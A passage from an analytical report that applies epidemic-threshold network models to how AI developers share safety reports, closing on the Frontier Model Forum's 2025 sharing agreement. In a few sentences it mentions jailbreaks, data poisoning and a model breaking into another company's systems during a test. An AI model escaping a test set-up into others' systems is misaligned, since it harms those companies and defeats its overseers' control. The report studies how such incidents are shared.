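Even above the threshold, information may not go far. On the dating network, the threshold was an average of 2.9 trusted contacts when members chose at random. With an average of three, telling 0.06% of members at the start was enough to inform about 10%, but informing half required telling about 10% first. Kosmidis and Bunde also tried four small networks of criminal acquaintances. In two, information spread widely only when people had an average of more than six trusted contacts, and in the other two it never did. A developer deciding whom to tell about an embarrassing incident faces a milder version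 of the same problem, since it has to trust the recipient not to repeat the story to a journalist or a rival.

### One-way links

If links carry reports in only one direction, a node has two degrees: k_in, the number of organisations it hears from, and k_out, the number it can tell. Reports arrive in proportion to k_in and leave in proportion to k_out, so the product of the two takes the place of the squared degree. Tanimoto (2011), in *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks*, obtained the same mean-field threshold for the SIS and SIR models:

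λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in·k_out⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the average number of incoming links, which always equals the average number of outgoing ones.

An organisation that receives reports from nine others and forwards them to none, as a regulator might, adds nothing to ⟨k_in·k_out⟩, although it is the best informed of the ten. If it forwards reports to one organisation, its product k_in·k_out rises from 0 to 9, and if it forwards them to all nine, the product rises to 81. Its first outgoing link therefore adds as much to ⟨k_in·k_out⟩ as nine outgoing links from an organisation that hears from only one other.

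The threshold vanishes when the organisations that hear the most reports also pass on the most. If every node has equal in- and out-degrees, the formula reduces to the familiar ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩. If the two degrees are unrelated, it becomes 1/⟨k⟩, the same as in a network without hubs. Tanimoto also gives a version for intermediate cases, using the correlation r between the two degrees. The values below assume a million nodes whose in-degrees and out-degrees both follow the yardstick distribution.

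| Correlation between hearing and telling (r) | Threshold λc |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.134 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.048 |

On an infinite scale-free network, any fixed correlation above zero between in-degree and out-degree would bring the threshold down to zero. *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks* reports positive correlations in several real networks, including some metabolic ones, but none of those networks was designed around an obligation to report. A law that requires many companies to report incidents to one office, but doesn't require the office to share them, creates a node with a high in-degree and, if the office shares nothing, an out-degree of zero.

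Most real networks mix one-way and two-way links. *Generalized percolation in random directed networks*, by Boguñá and Serrano, derives the condition for large-scale spread in such networks. If a fixed share of links, chosen at random, is two-way, the largest hubs have many two-way links. In an infinite scale-free network, those links alone remove the threshold, however small the share.

However, this result depends heavily on the size of the network. Suppose 1% of the links in a million-node yardstick network are two-way. A node at the end of a two-way link then has only 0.2 further two-way links on average, and a report needs an average above one to keep spreading along these links alone. The share of two-way links would have to exceed about 5% even if every holder always passed the report on. In an industry of a few dozen organisations, an occasional informal channel back from a regulator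 would help the organisations that receive reports through it, but it would not start a chain.

### Relevance that fades with distance

A virus infects whomever it reaches, but people pass on information selectively, to those they think will want it. People close together in a social network tend to have more in common, so an item usually becomes less interesting as it moves away from its source. Wu, Huberman and colleagues, in *Information Flow in Social Groups*, built this into the SIR model by letting the pass-on probability fall with the number of steps, d, from the source:

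T_d = T/(d + 1)^β

The source itself passes the item on with probability T, and the constant β sets how quickly interest fades. If a recipient has b onward contacts on average, the number of new recipients grows at each step only while bT/(d + 1)^β is greater than 1. For any finite b, this growth must eventually stop.

In the yardstick network at a million nodes, b is about 20. With T = 0.2 and β = 1, each recipient would tell four others if there were no fading, and the report would keep spreading until it had reached much of the network. With fading, a source with six contacts tells 1.2 of them on average. They tell 2 others each, the next recipients tell 1.33 each, and those after them tell 1 each. Later recipients each tell fewer than one other, so each round reaches fewer organisations than the last. On average, about 16 of the million organisations hear the report.

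Wu and colleagues defined an epidemic as an average outbreak of more than 10,000 nodes in a network of a million. When γ was 2 and few nodes had more than 100 links, the T needed for an epidemic rose from close to zero without fading to 0.54 with fading at β = 1.

They also concluded that outbreaks would stay finite on an infinite scale-free network, but this does not follow from their inequality. When γ is 3 or less and nothing limits degree, b is infinite, and dividing it by (d + 1)^β leaves it infinite. The result therefore depends on the limit of around 100 links in their numerical example. The conclusion is still reasonable for organisations, because they have a limited number of contacts.

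A simulation on a real email log gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues used a week of HP Labs email to more than 7,000 recipients. When every message had the same chance of passing on an item, the threshold was below 0.01. When they reduced that chance the further apart the sender and recipient were in the company hierarchy, the threshold rose to 0.20, and epidemics reached only about 50 people even when the original chance was 1. The simulation tested a slightly different idea, because it measured distance between the two correspondents rather than from the source. It also counted anyone outside the company as eight steps away, which cut the chance of passing an item into or out of the company to under 3% of its original value and may account for much of the effect.

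For safety reports, how much T falls with distance depends on the flaw. A mistake in how one developer configured its test environment interests companies with a similar set-up and few others. A vulnerability in a software component that everyone uses is as relevant six steps away as it is one step away, so there is no reason for T to fall.

### Contacts who know one another

Network researchers measure clustering, the tendency of a node's contacts to know one another, by the share of its pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, simulated the SIS model on networks of 100,000 nodes with γ = 3 and a clustering of 5/6, and found a threshold that did not fall as the networks grew:

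λc = 1/(⟨k⟩ − 1)

With six links per node, the threshold is 0.2, slightly higher than it would be without hubs. Eguíluz and Klemm attributed this to the hubs in these networks linking almost entirely to small nodes, whose average degree is ⟨k⟩ − 1, so that an infection seldom passes directly from one hub to another. Maps of the Internet from 1997, 1998 and 2000 showed a similar pattern. Their thresholds were between 0.007 and 0.012 according to the ordinary formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, but at least ten times as high in simulations.

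This seems to conflict with the proof by Boguñá and colleagues that an infection can get from hub to hub through small nodes, so keeping hubs from linking to each other does not restore a threshold. Moreno and Vázquez, in *Disease Spreading in Structured Scale-Free Networks*, resolved the conflict by looking at the overall shape of Eguíluz and Klemm's networks. Eguíluz and Klemm's method adds nodes one at a time, links each new node only to a small set of active nodes, and regularly deactivates one of the active nodes permanently. Old and new nodes therefore never link directly. The result is a long chain of stars, each made up of a hub and its neighbours. The typical distance between two nodes grows in proportion to the size of the network, whereas in most networks with hubs it grows far more slowly.

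An infection that starts at one node must spread along the chain. Moreno and Vázquez found a threshold of about 0.14 in that case, on a version of the network with γ of about 2.65. When they infected a fixed share of nodes at the start, the threshold vanished. Large stars can sustain an SIS infection by themselves, and when the initial infections are scattered across the network, many of these stars contain an infected node from the start. In the SIR model, nodes can't be reinfected, and infection spreads on these networks much as it would around a very long ring, where the threshold is 1.

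Clustering without the chain leaves the threshold at zero for γ up to 3. In *Percolation and Epidemic Thresholds in Clustered Networks*, Serrano and Boguñá counted each recipient's onward links, excluding those that lead back to the sender's neighbours. Weak clustering removes a limited number of links per step, while the total still grows without limit. Their simulations gave the same result for strong clustering.

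Clustering does reduce how far a report can spread. Serrano and Boguñá compared two networks of a million nodes with γ = 2.5. The largest connected group contained about 601,000 nodes in the unclustered network but about 125,000 in the most strongly clustered one, where a report would miss seven eighths of the network even if everyone who received it passed it on. *Percolation in clustered networks* (2009) also found that clustering makes epidemics smaller, and that it raises the threshold compared with unclustered networks that have the same degree correlations. A close circle of developers could therefore keep telling one another about a flaw while smaller companies outside the circle heard nothing.

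### When one telling is not enough

Complex contagion, in which being told once is not enough, describes a decision to take a product offline or warn customers better than it describes awareness of a report. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models nodes that act only when at least a share φ of their neighbours have acted.

At the start of a cascade, a node usually has only one neighbour that has acted. One neighbour is enough if 1/k is at least φ, which means that the node has no more than 1/φ links. Only these small nodes can carry the early stages, so a single initial node can set off a large cascade only if

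Σ k(k − 1)P(k) > ⟨k⟩, adding up over degrees k ≤ 1/φ

Without the restriction on k, this would be the condition for an SIR outbreak in which every telling succeeds. The restriction removes the hubs from the sum, so the sum stays finite however heavy the distribution's tail is.

The yardstick network has ⟨k⟩ = 6. The sum is about 7.1 over nodes with up to five links, and 4.8 over nodes with up to four. A large cascade is therefore possible if companies act once a fifth of their contacts have acted, but not if they wait until a quarter have. Making the network larger does not change this.

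Hubs are the last to act under this rule. At φ = 0.2, a company with five contacts acts after one of them does, while a company with a thousand contacts waits for 200. But once a hub acts, it raises the share of active contacts for each of its neighbours and may lead many of them to act at once.

A company might instead wait for a fixed number of independent sources, such as two. Hubs are then the easiest to convince, because an organisation with a thousand contacts is far more likely to hear from two of them than one with three contacts is. Whether hubs slow or speed up a cascade therefore depends on which rule companies follow. A testing firm that wants to know whether a flaw is real needs only a second confirmed case, while a developer deciding whether to publish may look at what most of its rivals have done.

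Under either rule, clustering becomes helpful. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) showed that long-distance links, which speed up simple contagion, can slow or stop complex contagion. A single link to a distant group brings only one source, and one is not enough. Groups whose members share several contacts can supply the second and third source, so overlapping links that are redundant for passing on news can help persuade companies to act on it.

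### Silent hubs

Research on vaccination gives the clearest estimate of how many hubs have to stay silent before reports stop spreading. A vaccinated node neither catches nor passes on an infection. A testing firm bound by confidentiality learns of a flaw but does not pass the report on, so it blocks the spread to others just as a vaccinated node does.

Silencing nodes at random does surprisingly little to stop an infection. If a share g of nodes, chosen without regard to degree, stays silent, the effective spreading rate falls from λ to λ(1 − g). An infinite scale-free network has a threshold of zero, so every node would have to be silent to stop the spread. On the yardstick network with a million nodes, silencing half of them at random raises the threshold from 0.048 to 0.097, so the infection would still persist at λ = 0.1.

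Silencing the largest hubs first is far more effective. If every node with more than k_t links is silent, the network behaves roughly as if k_t were the largest possible degree, and the threshold becomes 1/(m ln(k_t/m)). In the Barabási-Albert network, a share (m/k_t)² of nodes has more than k_t links. Combining the two gives the share that has to be silent to stop an infection with spreading rate λ:

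g_c ≈ e^(−2/(mλ))

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani obtained this formula by a fuller calculation that also accounted for the links that the remaining nodes lose. At λ = 0.1, stopping the spread in the yardstick network requires nodes with more than about 84 links to stay silent, which is about one node in 800. At λ = 0.25, the formula gives 7% of nodes. Their simulation of a Barabási-Albert network at λ = 0.25 suggested 16%, so the share can be well above one in a thousand when reports pass easily. If the silent nodes had been chosen at random, almost all nodes would have had to be silent.

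A threshold can return even if the silent firms are not exactly the largest hubs. Suppose a firm's chance of being silent is proportional to its degree, as it might be if firms with more clients signed more confidentiality agreements. According to Zhou and colleagues, the share of silent firms needed is then (mλ)²/3, or 3% at λ = 0.1. That is more than twenty times the share needed when only the largest hubs are silent, but still a small minority.

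Hubs also matter when they can tell only a few others at a time. Yang and colleagues gave every carrier two contacts per time step at λ = 0.8 and measured how many nodes had to be silent for the infection to die out. On Barabási-Albert networks, the share was 35% when the silent nodes were chosen at random and 7% when they were the largest hubs. A hub in this model contacts no more nodes per step than any other carrier, but so many nodes can contact it that it is almost always infected.

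Mutual trust makes silence even more damaging. In Kosmidis and Bunde's model, the number of trusted contacts each other node needs rises steeply with the share of silent nodes. Companies that are already selective about whom they tell have few other routes for a report when a partner doesn't pass it on.

In the network of one testing firm and nine clients, a single contract term that keeps the firm silent would be enough to bring a threshold back. The only remaining links would be those between clients A and B and between C and D. A report from client A could then reach only B, and a report from any of the five clients without a partner would reach no other client.

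Finding the hubs in a larger industry directly would require a map of who talks to whom, which perhaps nobody outside the industry has. Zhou and colleagues describe a vaccination method that doesn't need such a map, in which people are chosen at random and one random acquaintance of each is vaccinated. Since links lead to hubs more often than to other nodes, the acquaintances include many hubs. Someone who wanted safety reports to travel further could find hubs in a similar way, by asking randomly chosen companies to name one organisation they exchange reports with. They could then check what the named organisations' contracts allow them to pass on.

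### The altered thresholds

| Changed assumption | Threshold or condition | Counterpart among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| No node has more than k_c links (γ = 3) | λc ≈ 1/(m ln(k_c/m)) | A small industry, or a limited number of trusted contacts |
| Every carrier makes A contacts | λc = 1/A | A testing firm with few staff |
| A node with k links can use only C(k) of them | λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨C(k)²⟩ | Limited time for both hearing and telling |
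| Only nodes that trust each other share | An average of 2.1 to 3.2 trusted contacts in most of the networks tested | Reports that could embarrass the sender |
| Links are one-way | λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k_in·k_out⟩ | An office that receives reports and does not forward them |
| Relevance fades with each step | Growth stops when bT/(d + 1)^β falls below 1 | A flaw specific to one company's set-up |
| Neighbours know one another | Still zero for γ ≤ 3, unless the network is a long chain | A close circle of developers |
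| Nodes act after a share φ of neighbours has acted | Σ k(k − 1)P(k) over k ≤ 1/φ must exceed ⟨k⟩ | Waiting for others before warning customers |
| The largest hubs are silent | Spread stops at a silent share of about e^(−2/(mλ)) | Confidentiality clauses in testing contracts |

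## How information has spread on networks that were measured

The zero threshold is most likely to hold on networks with thousands or millions of members and very large hubs. Researchers have compared it with records of how computer viruses, emails, news stories and product recommendations spread on such networks. Hubs helped weakly transmitted items start spreading, but few of those items went far.

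### Computer viruses that lasted for months

For their 2001 paper, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated how long 814 computer viruses stayed in circulation, using figures published in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin between February 1996 and March 2000. Most vanished within two months. The rest died out exponentially, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for viruses that infect a disk's boot sector or spread in documents, and six to nine months for those that infect program files. With a 14-month lifetime, about 7% of the remaining viruses disappeared each month, even though antivirus software was usually on sale within days or weeks of the first report.

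These viruses persisted on only a tiny fraction of computers, which is hard to explain if there is a threshold. If every computer has six links, the threshold is 0.167 and the mean-field equations give an infected share of 1 − 1/(6λ). To keep that share between 0.01% and 1%, λ would have to lie between 0.16668 and 0.16835, and hundreds of different viruses are unlikely to all fall in such a narrow range. On an infinite Barabási-Albert network with the same average number of links, any λ between about 0.034 and 0.063 keeps the share within those limits. Simulated infections on such networks also reproduced the sharp early drop and the exponential decline.

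The main weakness is that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed the shape of the network. They reasoned that viruses in email attachments travel over connections much like those of the Internet, and that other viruses probably do too, since their survival curves look alike. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* supports part of this assumption by reporting a power law in a network of email addresses linked by messages sent between them. But for addresses inside the organisation, the number of outgoing links varied widely without following a clear power law, perhaps because the sample was small.

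The survival curves are also weaker evidence than they look, because if viruses have a constant monthly chance of disappearing, the share that survives declines exponentially whether or not the network has hubs. In the model, a virus's lifetime depends on its spreading rate, which nobody had measured, so the observed lifetimes could not test the model independently. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani themselves linked the long lifetimes to how slowly people adopted protective measures. The low, stable infection levels are better evidence for the model, but they depend on computers catching a virus repeatedly, whereas a company learns of a flaw only once.

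### Most chains stop after one step

Wu and colleagues simulated spread on an email log and also examined the mailboxes of 40 volunteers, 30 of them at HP Labs. They looked for attachments and web addresses in messages that someone had forwarded at least once. Only 5% of the 3,401 attachments and 10% of the 6,370 web addresses had reached more than one volunteer, and six attachments and 41 web addresses had reached more than five. Fourteen of those 41 addresses were advertisements that free email services had added to their users' messages, so people had spread them without choosing to.

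The HP Labs email network had hubs. Over three months, the number of correspondents per sender nearly followed a power law across 224,514 senders. The figures from the sampled mailboxes understate how far items travelled, because an attachment could have reached hundreds of people outside the sample.

*The Dynamics of Viral Marketing* (Leskovec, Adamic and Huberman, 2007) studied the record of an online retailer's entire referral programme. Customers could email friends about a book, film or album they had just bought. The first friend to buy it through the email received a 10% discount, and the sender received a matching credit. The record covers 15.6 million recommendations sent or received by 3.9 million people between June 2001 and May 2003.

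This network also had hubs, including one customer who sent 83,729 recommendations. Yet when Leskovec and colleagues linked everyone who exchanged a recommendation for any product, the largest connected group held only 2.5% of the people, and the next largest had 600 members. It took 69 recommendations to sell one book and 203 to sell one video. Among senders, 94% sent their first recommendation before receiving any.

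Leskovec and colleagues also recorded what recipients did at each step of a chain. The number of new recommendations per recipient is the chance that a recipient buys and recommends the product, multiplied by the average number of recommendations that such recipients send.

| Steps from the first buyer | Chance of buying and recommending | Recommendations sent by those who do | New recommendations per recipient |
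|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69% | 5.3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.49% | 24.4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.15% | 72.8 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.82% | 111.8 | 0.92 |

The last column stays below 1, so the average chain shrinks at every step. It rises close to 1 because the few people who recommend a product late in a chain tell a great many others. Part of the rise is probably due to selection, since only very heavily recommended products reach a fourth step.

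Hubs could explain why a few chains were far larger than the rest, but so could random growth. Suppose each step multiplies the number of recommendations by a random factor. The logarithm of the total is then a sum of random terms, which tends towards a normal distribution, so the total is log-normal. Most chains stay small and a few become huge, whatever the shape of the network. Leskovec and colleagues proposed this model and showed that, when the random factors vary a lot, its results look like a power law over a wide range.

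The retailer's customers had to spend money to take part, which may have kept chains short. However, *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) found the same pattern in seven online settings where taking part required anything from a click to a purchase. The settings included 80,000 news stories and 540,000 videos on Twitter, a Facebook application with about 2,500 users, and an internet phone service with 1.8 million customers. In all seven, the vast majority of cascades ended within one step of the person who started them, and longer chains accounted for a tiny share of all adoptions. Even in the largest cascades, most people were often one step away from a few dominant individuals.

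### Stories above the threshold that stayed small

Data from Digg, a site where users voted for news stories and could see what their friends had voted for, show that chains can be short for reasons other than the items being below the threshold. Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011), in *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, traced 3,553 stories that reached the site's front page in June 2009. They reconstructed a network of 279,634 users and 1.7 million links, in which the number of followers per user had a power-law distribution with γ of about 2.

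The model did well at predicting whether a story could spread. The average user had about six followers, so the threshold would have been about 16.7% without hubs. On the actual network, it was 0.59%. When exactly one of a user's friends had voted for a story, the user voted for it 1.3% of the time, which is more than twice the actual threshold but less than a tenth of the threshold without hubs. Nearly all the stories were above the actual threshold, though this was partly because Digg had already picked them for its front page.

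Cascades that began with a story's submitter were still small, averaging 156 votes, and only three passed 1,000. The largest, for a story about Michael Jackson's death, reached about 5% of active users. A standard SIR simulation predicted cascades about ten times as large as the actual ones.

The difference came mainly from how users reacted to seeing a story again. About 63% of the users who saw a story through a friend had more than one friend who voted for it. In the SIR model, each of those friends adds another chance of infection, so a user with ten such friends should vote about 12% of the time. Real users with ten such friends voted about a tenth as often as that, hardly more than users with one. Ver Steeg and colleagues therefore simulated users who decide whether to vote when they first see a story and ignore it afterwards. The simulated cascades were then about as large as the real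 ones.

This change barely affects the threshold, because few users have seen a story twice when it starts to spread. Later, a growing share of each voter's followers have already seen the story and decided not to vote for it. A story that starts above the threshold can therefore fall below it as it spreads. The chance of passing a story on also fell after about 100 votes, possibly because the story was no longer new, or because it had reached the front page and no longer needed votes.

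Clustering made the effect stronger. Ver Steeg and colleagues compared the real network with a randomly rewired one in which every user kept the same number of links. Tightly connected groups made it easier for a story to start spreading, lowering the threshold from 0.0093 to 0.0059, but they also exposed the same people to it repeatedly.

Leskovec and colleagues found something similar among shoppers, whose chance of buying a product rose with the first few recommendations and then levelled off. Safety reports could easily follow the same pattern. A security team that has decided a report does not apply to its company's product is unlikely to reconsider when two more contacts forward it. If that decision was wrong, repeated copies from hubs will do little to correct it.

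### Popularity through large broadcasts

Twitter offers a more direct test of the model because researchers could observe enough events to study the very rare large ones. Goel and colleagues tracked about a billion introductions of news stories, videos, images and petitions over 12 months from July 2011, counting an introduction each time someone posted an item independently. The introductions and their reposts came to about 1.2 billion posts, or only about one repost for every five introductions. About one introduction in a thousand became even moderately popular, and closer to one in a million became a "viral hit".

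The average distance between people in a cascade was typically short, whether the cascade was large or small, so an item's popularity depended mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast. But some large cascades passed through many generations of users, and others combined chains and broadcasts in almost every proportion.

Goel and colleagues then ran more than 100 billion simulations of an SIR-like infection on networks of 25 million nodes. On a random network without large hubs, the model could not reproduce even the general features of the Twitter data. With a scale-free network and a low, constant infection rate, it reproduced many of them, but not the wide variation in how chain-like the cascades were.

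This is the best support for the model in any of the information studies, because hubs and a low infection rate together produced a realistic mix of many failures and a few large successes. It also shows that hubs mostly work by telling a great many people at once.

### Contagion or a common cause

Several of these studies infer who influenced whom from the order in which people acted. On Digg, for example, someone who found a story on the front page and voted for it could still count as part of a friend's cascade. Goel, Watts and Goldstein used a similar method for four of their seven settings and described the resulting chains as an upper limit on real influence. Their finding that chains are short is more convincing because the method would tend to make chains look too long.

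Shalizi and Thomas explain why timing alone does not solve the problem. If two people became friends because they share a hidden trait, such as a taste for risk, what one did yesterday is a clue to that trait, and so to what the other will do tomorrow. Controlling for each person's own earlier behaviour does not remove the connection.

Researchers have tried to separate influence from other reasons that connected people behave alike. Aral and colleagues studied the spread of an online service by comparing people who matched on 46 recorded characteristics, which helps only if those characteristics capture every relevant trait. Christakis and Fowler used one-sided friendships, in which only one person names the other as a friend. If the person who names the friend follows the friend's behaviour more closely than the friend follows theirs, this seems to indicate influence, since a shared cause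 should affect both equally.

Shalizi and Thomas showed that this second method can fail too. They simulated people with a hidden trait between 0 and 1. The chance of a potential friendship was 50% for two people with the same trait value and about 5% for two at opposite ends of the scale. The trait determined how people behaved and nobody influenced anyone else, yet the one-sided pattern still appeared. This can happen when people differ systematically in the trait from the friends they name, and the trait's effect on behaviour varies along its scale.

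A better comparison is with someone similar who could not have had any influence. Shalizi and Thomas describe how Elwert and Christakis used such a person to estimate how much similarity alone contributes. Anything beyond that is presumably influence. For AI developers, the equivalent is to compare two clients of the same testing firm that exchange reports with two that do not. If the two that do not exchange reports find the same flaw just as close together in time, the firm's shared test set-up is a likelier explanation than a report passed between clients. The shared set-up is an obvious possibility for the break-ins that four developers disclosed in 2026.

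### How common scale-free networks are

Digg and Twitter had very large hubs, but researchers disagree about how many real networks are scale-free. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) tested 928 biological, technological, transport and social networks.

Their test first chooses a minimum degree, k_min, because a power law may hold only for well-connected nodes. It then finds the exponent that best fits the degrees of the remaining nodes. The best fit may still be poor, so a goodness-of-fit test estimates the probability that a true power law would produce data at least this far from the fitted curve. If that probability is below 0.1, the test rejects the power law.

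Another distribution may fit the data better even when the power law passes. The last step therefore calculates how likely the data are under the power law and under each of four alternatives, including the log-normal, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Many networks had several lists of degrees, such as one for incoming and one for outgoing links, so Broido and Clauset categorized each network by the share of its lists that passed.

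| Category | Main requirement | Share of networks |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No alternative fits better, for at least half the lists | 46% |
| Weakest | The test does not reject a power law, for at least half the lists | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes above k_min | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 | 10% |
| Strongest | As Strong, for at least 90% of the lists | 4% |
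| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. In 88% of the networks, a log-normal distribution fitted at least as well as a power law. No social network was in the Strong category, but 28% of technological networks were. The social networks included links between Norwegian boards of directors, which resemble a network of AI companies more than most of the others do. About half of those showed weak evidence of a power law.

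Barabási, who co-created the Barabási-Albert model, replied to an earlier version of the paper in *Love is All You Need* (2018). He argued that real networks are too complicated to follow a pure power law, because nodes disappear, old nodes form new links, and some nodes attract links more easily than others. He also pointed out that the test performed poorly on artificial networks whose structure was known. None of the networks grown by preferential attachment, the method behind the Barabási-Albert model, reached the Strongest category, while 51% of purely random networks reached Weakest.

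The first of these results came partly from requiring nearly all of a network's degree lists to pass. In the published paper, Broido and Clauset also tried requiring only one list to pass. Under that rule, the preferential-attachment networks reached the Strongest category, but only 18% of real networks did.

A looser definition of a power law gives a very different result. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) let the distribution take any shape at low degrees, as long as it approaches a power law at very high ones. They estimated the exponent γ in three ways for 115 networks with more than 1,000 nodes each, and called a network power-law if all three estimates were below 5. Of the networks with two-way links, 49% qualified. But the threshold for reports that each organisation learns once vanishes only when γ is at most 3, so some of these networks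 would still have a threshold.

*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) also argues that many networks are scale-free. It checks whether smaller samples of a network's nodes have the same pattern as the whole, after allowing for their size, and finds that they do in many networks. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that clearer terminology would remove much of the controversy.

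The epidemic threshold depends more on the size of ⟨k²⟩ than on whether a network is classed as scale-free, and the two sides disagree less about this than their titles suggest. Barabási argues that a network with an unusually high ⟨k²⟩ behaves in many ways like a scale-free one, even if it does not follow a pure power law. Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for finding the threshold of a network that is merely heavy-tailed. For example, a log-normal network with an average of six links, where the logarithm of the degree has a standard deviation of 1.5, has a mean-field threshold of about 0.018, lower than the 0.048 of a million-node Barabási-Albert network with the same average.

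However, the log-normal threshold does not keep falling as the network grows. A threshold of zero requires ⟨k²⟩ to increase without limit, and Broido and Clauset found little sign of this when they compared networks of different sizes. Networks with 100 to 1,000 nodes often had a higher ratio of ⟨k²⟩ to ⟨k⟩² than networks thousands of times larger. The comparison mixes very different kinds of network, so it can't rule out that the ratio rises with size within one kind. Still, real data support low thresholds much better than a threshold of zero.

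### Why a few dozen nodes cannot show a power law

Even if 40 AI organisations exactly followed a power law with exponent γ = 3, nobody could confirm it from their links. The standard error of an estimated exponent is about (γ − 1)/√n, where n is the number of nodes above k_min. If all 40 organisations were above k_min, the standard error would be 0.32 and the 95% range would run from about 2.4 to 3.6. That range includes both networks whose threshold vanishes and networks whose threshold does not. Narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 1,500 organisations.

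There would also be too few large hubs to distinguish a power law from other distributions. With a minimum of three links each, only about four of the 40 organisations would have more than ten links. Broido and Clauset asked for at least 50 nodes above k_min, and in their 2018 preprint they called this a fairly weak requirement that only excludes cases where the curve obviously fits noise. *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) argues that nobody knows how much data an accurate classification needs.

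Under the looser definition, no amount of data is enough for a formal test. Voitalov and colleagues explain that this definition describes only what happens as degrees grow towards infinity. Any finite list of degrees could come from a distribution that becomes a power law only at higher degrees, or from one that resembles a power law but stops doing so at higher degrees. They therefore compare several estimates of the exponent to see whether the estimates agree.

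Someone with a list of who shares reports with whom in the AI industry would not need to settle this question. They could calculate ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ from it, or simulate how reports spread over the actual links, without assuming anything about larger networks.

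## Private sharing between developers and why companies hold back

In one part of the AI industry, it is public knowledge which developers can share reports with each other. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange safety information. Each company can therefore report a problem to the other five, but it still has to decide whether it wants its rivals to know about it.

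### What the agreement covers

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers worked with the Forum for about a year to define what they would share. The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

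None of the three categories is specifically for incidents. If a model breaks into another company's systems during a test, it has shown a capability of concern, but the mistake in the test set-up that let it out does not clearly fit any category.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which recipients may use shared information, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to generate training data that closes a known safety gap. All nine concern safety or security, which gives the sender some protection against a rival using the information to compete.

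The list does not include warning customers or companies outside the Forum, although its entry for safety research includes enabling independent evaluations. A report may therefore stop at the company that receives it, even if that company has thousands of customers with the same problem.

The Forum also built what it calls legal and technical architecture to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public descriptions do not specify whether a report goes to all five other companies or only to those the sender chooses.

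### What the companies shared in the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that in the first year the companies had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts (requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends) in biology and cybersecurity. Three months later, the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

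The Forum has not published the number of reports, their dates, who sent them or which improvements each led to. Without these details, outsiders cannot estimate the pass-on probability or trace a single chain. The account also comes from an organisation that the companies support. Still, a collection of working jailbreaks is useful to attackers and embarrassing to the company whose model it defeats, so if rivals exchange such collections, they are sharing more than trivial material.

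The Forum has named the source of a report in two cases, both from before the agreement. It helped notify researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. Both companies published these findings, so their rivals gained at most earlier or more direct notice.

In February 2026, the Forum announced plans for a pilot with non-members, starting with other frontier AI developers. In June, its executive director told a US House subcommittee that the Forum still had six members, all party to the agreement (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, has no announcement of an outside participant, and the last new members it mentions are Amazon and Meta, in May 2024. A confidential pilot could have started without an announcement.

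### A closed group of six

The Forum's channel meets some of the assumptions behind the zero threshold. Reports can travel in both directions, and a company often needs to hear a report only once, because its security team can test a jailbreak itself. But the zero threshold also assumes a very large network with hubs. The channel has only six companies, and each is linked to the other five, so none can be a hub within the group.

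If T is the same for every pair of companies and they tell one another separately, we can calculate exactly how far a report is likely to spread.

| Pass-on probability T | Average number of the other five that hear | Chance that none of them hears | Chance that all of them hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 59% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 3% | 81% |

For reports that a company learns once, the large-network formula ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) gives this group a threshold of 0.25. With only six companies, reach rises steadily with T rather than jumping at that value, so getting companies to share more readily helps at every level. No other arrangement of links could do better, because every pair of companies is already linked. If the Forum instead sends each report to everyone, the table does not apply, and a report's spread depends only on whether the first company submits it.

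Companies outside the group, including xAI and every Chinese developer, have no link to this channel. Admitting them would not make the network scale-free. If the Forum grew to 40 companies that could all reach one another, each would have 39 links and none would be a hub. The Forum itself could become a hub by collecting and forwarding reports, but a single hub would not give the network a power-law distribution of links.

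### What it costs to tell a rival

The model treats T as a given number. In practice, T is the result of a decision, and several costs weigh on it.

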